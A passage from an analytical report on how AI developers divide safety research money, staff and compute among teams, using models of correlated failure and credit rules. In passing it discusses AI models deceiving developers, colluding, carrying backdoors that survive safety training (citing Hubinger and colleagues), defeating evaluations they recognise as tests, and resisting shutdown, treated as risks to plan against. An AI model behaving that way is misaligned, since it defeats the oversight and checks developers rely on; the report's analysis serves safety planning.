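There is less evidence about Google DeepMind's budget. Its safety researchers published a summary of their work in August 2024 that described one group for alignment, which included interpretability and scalable oversight, and another called Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. This resembles Anthropic's division, and both companies covered several of the approaches in this report. It is unclear from the summary whether each group had its own compute or had to ask for it.

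### Counting publications

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It found few or no papers in three areas: multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, and models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The think tank didn't expect companies' incentives to work on these areas to grow much.

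Those gaps fit the theory of crowding, in which teams with similar incentives neglect the same work. But 80 papers spread over three companies and nine approaches average about three per company for each approach, so one prolific researcher changing jobs could change the pattern. The period also ended before Anthropic and others did much of their work on misbehaving models and groups of AI agents.

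More recently, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) examined the overall share of research devoted to safety, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then used a statistical model to estimate how the share of safety publications had changed at each company up to 2025.

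Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke because the company has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke warned that publication share may be only weakly related to what the companies spend on safety.

The samples are small, with roughly 6 posts a year from OpenAI, 17 from Anthropic and 78 papers from Google DeepMind. If half of a year's publications were about safety, the 90% margin of error for that year alone would be about 34 percentage points for OpenAI, 20 for Anthropic and 9 for Google DeepMind. Finke's statistical model narrows these margins by using data from neighbouring years, but the ranges for the three companies still overlap or nearly do.

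Readers of the post found larger problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. Companies also keep private most research that would improve their best models, which makes the safety share look larger. Finke expected companies to publish successful results eventually, perhaps six months late, but the reader replied that they rarely do.

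The safety share can fall even when safety research hasn't changed. If a company publishes 20 safety posts a year while its other posts grow from 20 to 60, the share drops from 50% to 25%. Finke allows that something like this may have happened at Anthropic as its product teams began to publish more.

The count also doesn't measure diversification. A company whose four safety teams each publish five papers on different approaches gets the same score as one whose four teams publish as many papers on a single approach. A count by approach, like the think tank's, would separate those two companies, but it would still miss duplication in unpublished work. Finke also reports hearing from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that they have more trouble getting resources and permission to publish. If that is right, a shortage of papers from one team could reflect its publication rules as easily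 as its budget.

### Techniques that fail together

Even a full list of projects would not show whether they diversify or duplicate one another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists "defence in depth" among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to the same idea in its plans for preventing misuse. Defence in depth means using several safeguards, each meant to be enough by itself, so that the system stays safe if some of them fail.

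How much protection multiple safeguards provide depends on whether they fail at the same time. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

Partial correlation does much of the damage too. For two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the formula from the start of this report puts the chance that both fail at

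0.01 + 0.09ρ

If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. A correlation of 0.2 between their failures raises that to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback replaces most of those people with an AI system that follows written rules.
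- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker model to teach a stronger one.
- Debate trains models to argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Amplification has a person break a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
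- Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals.

Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions that might make these techniques fail. "Perhaps" in this table marks cases that they consider unclear, or where their summary and discussion disagree.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Amplification, Scientist AI; perhaps debate |
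| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; perhaps Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to deceive their developers | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering; perhaps amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; perhaps amplification and Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
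| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback has five of the seven weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same five, plus collusion. If a developer already uses human feedback and funds one team for each of the other two, it would have three differently named approaches but no protection in any of the five conditions where human feedback may fail. By this analysis, OpenAI's Superalignment team did not add much diversity when it worked on weak-to-strong supervision, though it might have done so with the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

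Replacing those two teams with one on representation engineering would leave only two shared weaknesses, early deception and bad generalisation. Representation engineering and debate share only the weakness of bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them. Combining them may be difficult, because debate relies on a model learning its abilities and values in the same process, while developers now teach most abilities first and adjust behaviour afterwards. Also, neither an interpretability team nor a debate team would be responsible for the combination, so each might leave it to the other.

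Cost explains much of the overlap. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all fit easily into the way developers already build models, so they share many of the same weaknesses. Amplification and Scientist AI share fewer of those weaknesses but would cost much more or produce less capable models. A team with a small budget and a deadline has good reason to choose a cheap, familiar technique, as in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, where unusual projects carry a penalty and rivals choose projects that are too similar. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for the expensive techniques and suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them.

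There is some experimental evidence that safety techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it behave badly. Training with human feedback, on harmless examples and against hostile inputs could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

But the table rests on argument, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It doesn't estimate how likely any of the seven conditions is, so if early deception is far more likely than all the others, debate is worth more than a count of weaknesses suggests. Dung and Mai also leave out evaluations and monitoring, which detect or contain problems instead of training a model to behave well. These may provide more independent protection, although a model that has learned to deceive its training would also defeat any evaluation it can recognise as a test.

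Dung and Mai give another reason to fund a technique that a developer doesn't need yet. If models began to resist being shut down, for instance, a developer could switch to a training method that made resistance less likely, but only if somebody had already developed it. Work on such a method may produce nothing for years, so a manager who reviews budgets every quarter will find it easy to cut.

### New teams by the end of 2026

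On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has until December 31 to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

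The five commitments require a new team but don't specify how much money or compute it should have, or who decides. OpenAI's 2023 promise specified an amount but gave the team no control over it. A company could meet the first deadline by relabeling existing staff, and even a company that took the commitment seriously could take the staff and processors from interpretability or scalable oversight.

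All six companies have also agreed to form the same kind of team. Some of that duplication is necessary because each company has to monitor its own models, but the companies could share the research behind the monitors. If six teams independently develop the same method for detecting deception, most of them could have used another team's work, and all six might miss the same deception.

The external auditors could learn far more than blogs and share filings reveal, if the companies let them. The five commitments set no deadline for the audits, and none covers access to a company's compute records. A quarterly record of the processors each safety team requested and received, the projects it used them for, and the projects it abandoned would have answered most of the questions about Superalignment. It would also show which teams were working on the same thing.

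## What follows for dividing a safety budget

To decide whether to separate two teams working on the same thing, a developer needs to know how likely each approach is to succeed and how often two attempts at the same approach fail together.

### Two teams and one goal

The numbers in this example are invented. Two teams want to solve one problem, such as detecting when a model is deceiving its users. Approach A has a 50% chance of success, and approach B has a 30% chance whether or not A succeeds. If both teams try A, their results have a correlation of 0.6.

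The chance that at least one team succeeds is 60% if both work on A and 65% if one works on A and the other on B. The developer should therefore want the teams to separate, even though B is less promising.

The teams, however, would both stay on A. Suppose solving the problem brings 1 unit of credit, which successful teams share equally. If both work on A, each expects 0.30 units. A team that moved to B would have a 15% chance of succeeding alone and a 15% chance of succeeding alongside its rival, so it would expect only 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.225 units.

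If attempts at A were independent, the developer would want both teams to stay on A, because at least one of them would succeed 75% of the time, compared with 65% if they separated.

The rule behind these results is simple. Let p be A's chance of success and b be B's. With one team already on A, a second team matters only if the first one fails. When that happens, another team on A succeeds with probability p(1 − ρ), and a team on B succeeds with probability b. The teams should therefore separate when

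b > p(1 − ρ)

In the example, p(1 − ρ) is 0.2 and b, B's chance of success, is 0.3. The answer changes when ρ falls below 0.4. But teams that share credit equally won't separate unless b is above 0.4, so the developer has a problem whenever b is between 0.2 and 0.4.

Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are mostly unrelated to those of other techniques, even if it fails more often.

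The rule depends heavily on B being independent of A. If the correlation between the two approaches were above about 0.22, the advantage of separating would disappear. A shared dataset or a shared assumption about how models behave could easily produce a correlation that high.

The example also assumes that the teams agree on what success means. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that researchers use "alignment" for several aims, and that work serving one can set back another. If A and B serve different aims, the developer has to decide how much it values each aim before it compares the teams' odds of success.

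### Rewards that would separate the teams

The developer could leave the choice to the teams and change what earns credit. The table shows what a team can expect under several rules if its rival is working on A.

| Rule for credit | Staying on A | Moving to B | Does a team move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful teams share equally | 0.300 | 0.225 | No |
| Every successful team gets full credit | 0.500 | 0.300 | No |
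| Success on B earns 1.4 times as much | 0.300 | 0.315 | Yes |
| A team loses 0.2 if its rival succeeds on the same approach | 0.200 | 0.225 | Yes |
| Both teams share the credit if either succeeds | 0.300 | 0.325 | Yes |
| A sole winner gets 60% and the other team 40% | 0.300 | 0.305 | Yes |

Giving every winner full credit makes crowding worse. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) show in a model in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* that it can lead every researcher to the same project, even if that project is only slightly more important than the others. They consider full credit unrealistic, since researchers lose something when somebody else makes the same discovery, but they doubt that the loss is as much as half. If each winner kept 90% of the credit, all the researchers could still choose the same project when it was just over 11% more important than the rest.

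Extra credit for B gets the teams to separate if it is more than 1.33 times the usual amount. But if two attempts at B were as correlated as two attempts at A, offering more than about 2.2 times the usual amount would draw both teams to B, where their combined chance of success would be only 38%. If B had a 25% chance of success, the teams should still separate, but the developer would have to offer more than 1.6 times the usual credit.

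The deduction in the fourth row is a version of what Carmon and colleagues call a scoop penalty, which represents the disappointment and wasted work when somebody else solves your problem. They prove that, for equally able researchers, a suitable penalty guarantees that the best allocation is less than 1.5 times as good as the one researchers choose. Without the penalty, the ratio can approach 2. They couldn't prove that it helps when researchers differ in ability, but it did in their simulations. Like paying only a sole finder, a formal penalty would give safety teams a reason to hope that their colleagues fail.

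Making the prize depend on the size of the winner's lead can also encourage variety. In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler study a buyer who wants an innovation from one of two identical suppliers but doesn't know which approach is best. A fixed prize produces no variety, because both suppliers choose the approach with the best average prospects. Their preferred contest has two possible prices. After everyone has seen the results, each supplier asks for the low price or the high one, and the buyer chooses the better deal. A supplier can win at the high price only if its innovation is better by at least the difference between the prices.

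Suppliers with similar approaches get similar results, so they are unlikely to win the high price. The buyer can get almost any degree of variety by changing the gap between the prices. A version of this rule for the two safety teams would have to give a team that succeeds alone more than 2.5 times the credit that two successful teams share. Real teams may need less encouragement to diversify than Letina and Schmutzler's suppliers if they already have different expertise.

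A joint reward removes the motive to crowd, since each team gains whenever the overall chance of success rises, but it doesn't determine which team moves off A. A short conversation would settle that. If the teams can't talk and each chooses at random with the probabilities that are best for it, they succeed about 61% of the time, hardly better than if both stay on A.

Shirking is harder to prevent. Under a joint reward, a team on B that stopped working would lose only 0.075 units of credit, compared with 0.225 when only successful teams get credit. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, shows that even when nobody can observe how hard anyone works, collaborators on risky research can have the right incentives if whoever makes the breakthrough gets a different share of the credit from the others. If the developer can't tell who made the breakthrough, it can divide the credit according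 to how hard each collaborator was working when it happened.

Wu's model concerns effort, not the choice of approach, but unequal shares of the credit can help with both. In the example, a team will move to B as long as a sole winner gets less than 62.5% of the credit. A 60–40 split meets this condition, and a team on B would lose 0.105 if it stopped working.

### What a manager would have to know

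A manager could assign one team to B. This settles which team moves, and it works even if the teams care mainly about their reputations outside the company. It may also be the only option in some cases, since Bergstrom and colleagues point to earlier work in which no system of credit produced the best division of researchers.

But the manager has to judge B's prospects. Suppose B is equally likely to have a 30% or a 10% chance of success, and the teams know which. If it is 10%, both teams should stay on A, because splitting them would reduce the overall chance of success from 60% to 55%.

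| Who decides | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| Teams that share credit equally | 60% |
| A manager who guesses | 60% |
| A manager who judges B correctly 80% of the time | 61.5% |
| Teams that get 1.4 times the credit for success on B | 62.5% |
| A manager who is always right | 62.5% |

A manager who does better than guessing outperforms teams with badly designed rewards, but only a perfect manager can match teams with well-designed ones. The comparison favours the teams because it assumes they always know B's odds. Even with teams, someone still has to choose the reward.

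### Choosing the approaches but not the methods

A manager could choose the approaches and let each team decide how to pursue its own. The US government did something like this in Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. BloombergQuint's *Operation Warp Speed Hedges Bets on Different Vaccine Platforms* reports that every candidate had to use one of four vaccine technologies. The companies developed the vaccines themselves. The programme's leaders wanted two candidates for each technology, according to an article they wrote that is quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*.

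Having two candidates of each type protects against a whole technology failing and against one company making a mistake with a technology that works. By the end of January 2021, five of the programme's six candidates had reached the last phase of clinical trials and two had emergency authorisation, according to GAO, the US government's auditor. Both authorised vaccines used messenger RNA, so the second attempt at a successful approach also succeeded. One well-funded programme can't show that the same plan would suit a developer with a small fixed budget, which might have to choose between a second attempt and another approach.

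This arrangement prevents crowding without requiring the manager to design experiments. *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development* supports leaving methods to the researchers, arguing that autonomy leads to more competent decisions about specific problems and can also motivate people. The main drawback is that the manager's list may omit something important. Teams may also drift back to the work they prefer while keeping the assigned label.

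Programme directors at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's research agency, normally choose which problems to work on. Every three years, according to ExecutiveGov, the agency also invites proposals on anything that fits its mission, and an official said this uncovers "areas that we had no idea existed". A developer could similarly reserve a small part of its safety budget for proposals that fit none of its listed approaches.

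### A minimum for each approach and a reserve

Unfashionable approaches can lose all their researchers at once. In the earlier example of ten teams, nobody worked on the third approach after its credit fell from 10 points to 8. A guaranteed minimum would prevent this by reserving enough money and compute for at least one team.

The minimum has to be large enough to support a real experiment, but it can also keep a bad approach funded. If B's chance of success turned out to be 10%, a permanent guarantee would lower the developer's chance of success by 5 percentage points. A guarantee of two or three years would limit that loss while still protecting slow work from quarterly cuts.

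*Strategic Resource Allocation* examines a related arrangement in which a company sets aside "strategic buckets" of money for particular kinds of project. Under some conditions, buckets can lead to the best possible allocation even though senior managers know less about each project than the people running it. But those conditions include penalties for failed projects, which can also make companies reject profitable projects or attempt less ambitious ones. Safety teams already have reason to avoid work that may fail, so a developer should be wary of adding such penalties.

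A reserve addresses the opposite problem, in which money isn't moved after the evidence has changed. In the two-team example, the developer could fund one team on A and hold back the rest. Half the time, A would succeed and the developer could spend the reserve on something else. If A failed, the developer could use the reserve to fund B. The overall chance of success would still be 65%, but the average cost would fall by a quarter. The disadvantage is delay, because work on B can't start until A has failed.

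ARPA-E's staff can extend, shorten, expand or end projects after they begin. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff often did, most commonly by changing the timeline. Staff reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This may be because staff correctly identified weak projects, or because the cuts disrupted useful ones.

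A developer that reacts mainly to visible failures will tend to take money from approaches that show results slowly. It can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what each team should have learned by the next review. Fixed dates and written criteria also leave less room for lobbying. Managers still need to understand the work. Cambridge Judge Business School describes how headquarters that oversee many dissimilar businesses may lack detailed knowledge of each one, and so move money between them more slowly.

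### Paying teams to check results

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. An evaluation team misses the ability 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2.2%. If a second, independent team also finds nothing, it falls to about 0.4%.

But if the correlation between the two teams' mistakes is 0.8, the second check lowers the chance only to 1.8%. A developer that pays for replication should therefore ask the second team to use different data, test questions and, where possible, software.

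A separate fund for replication keeps it from always losing out to new research. The second team should get credit for completing a careful check, whatever it finds. Otherwise it may prefer to find a dramatic disagreement rather than a reassuring confirmation. Each replication uses people and compute that could have gone to a new approach, so the developer might reserve replication for results that affect whether it releases a model.

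Comparing two teams can also encourage both to work carefully. *Incentives, Informational Economies of Scale, and Benchmarking* finds that hiring two managers to investigate two projects can be best even when the projects are certain to succeed or fail together. The second investigation reveals nothing new about the projects, but it lowers the cost of motivating the managers. The rule for separating teams leaves out this benefit and the value of confirming a result.

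### Dividing compute separately from staff

Two teams of five people can need very different amounts of compute, because one might study small models while the other trains large ones. If the developer divides compute in proportion to staff, the first team may have idle processors while the second waits for compute.

Allocating compute separately prevents this waste but gives a lot of power to whoever controls the processors. A fully staffed team can't do much without compute, as accounts of OpenAI's Superalignment team showed. The developer could guarantee each team enough compute for its basic work and share the rest, charging teams for the delays they cause.

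The total amount available for safety matters as well as how it is divided. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic's filing to sell shares describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The same processors can serve customers, develop stronger models or do safety research. Gan models a regulator that can take extra compute for safety from either of the other two uses.

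In Gan's main scenario, safety starts with 5% of a lab's compute, and the lab's total compute doubles every six months. A constant 5% share would double over the same period, whereas OpenAI's 2023 promise covered only a fixed amount. Gan also finds that safety should receive more compute relative to customers early on, because what researchers learn early reduces all later risks.

Committing a constant share of compute to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside in most of the cases Gan tests. The exception is when safety research also speeds up the development of stronger models. These results depend on assumed risks. They support guaranteeing the whole safety budget a share of compute, but they don't show how to divide it among teams, because Gan treats safety research as a single activity.

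### When to leave everything to the teams

Full local control makes most sense when the teams know much more than the managers and get credit for what they add to the whole company. It also helps if attempts at the same approach are fairly independent, because it then does little harm for some teams to choose the same one. According to *Strategic Resource Allocation*, leaving decisions to project managers is most useful for challenging projects. Much of AI safety research probably fits that description.

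A strong need for coordination doesn't necessarily require a central manager. *When does coordination require centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company whose division heads each have private information and may distort what they tell others. As coordination becomes more important, they communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters, so leaving the decisions to them can be better even when coordination is extremely important.

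In the same model, Matouschek and colleagues find that control by headquarters is best when division heads care strongly about their own divisions and the need for coordination is large enough. Division heads also tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other, so headquarters can be better informed than any of them.

Full central control therefore suits a developer whose teams compete for outside recognition, share many of the same weaknesses and depend on the same engineers and processors. The manager must also be able to judge research and have a reason to care about the overall result. Mosca assumes that the State meets both of these conditions, but a research manager may meet neither.

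Central managers can take risks. In a later study of ARPA-E, Goldstein and Kearney found that its programme directors tended to fund proposals that divided expert reviewers, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. They found no significant loss in short-term performance. But ARPA-E hires directors to run ambitious programmes, and Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think its model suits research with a clear mission on early-stage technologies, in fields where the existing innovation system works poorly. A manager who also has to meet a product deadline might choose differently.

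### What a developer could measure

To measure overlap, a developer could ask every team to write a short plan before it sees anyone else's. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote which plan could sort the plans by approach and note the data, models and tests each would use. If six of ten teams choose one approach, three choose a second and one chooses a third, 18 of the 45 possible pairs of teams, or 40%, share an approach. The developer could repeat the count after changing how it divides the budget.

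The company could also ask each team privately what it would work on if only the company's joint result mattered. A team that would work on something different is probably choosing its current work for the credit. If every team would still choose the same approach, new rewards won't lead them to different ones.

Joint failures are easier to measure for finished methods than for research projects. The developer could build 100 test models, each with one hidden flaw, and record which flaws each method finds. Suppose two versions of method A each find 50 flaws, including 40 of the same ones. Their results have a correlation of 0.6, and together they find 60. If method B finds 30, including 15 that the first version of A missed, then that version and B together find 65.

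These results match the example of two teams, but a difference of 5 flaws in 100 could easily be luck. The developer would need about 300 test models before a difference of that size was twice its standard error. Even then, hidden flaws that researchers create may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. A developer with ten projects also can't reliably estimate how often whole projects fail together. It would have to rely partly on reasoning about shared weaknesses, as Dung and Mai do.

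Finally, the developer could record each project's approach, staff and compute before and after every budget review, along with the reason for any change. If several teams move to whichever approach has just had a success, they may be seeking credit or learning from good evidence. Later results would help show which. If money almost never moves, the reserve isn't working as intended.

The records would show what happened to projects that survived, but not what the cancelled ones might have achieved. When managers can't decide between several projects, they could choose at random which to continue. Over enough reviews, the results would show how much the developer loses by ending projects of that kind, though this would take a long time with only a few close decisions a year.
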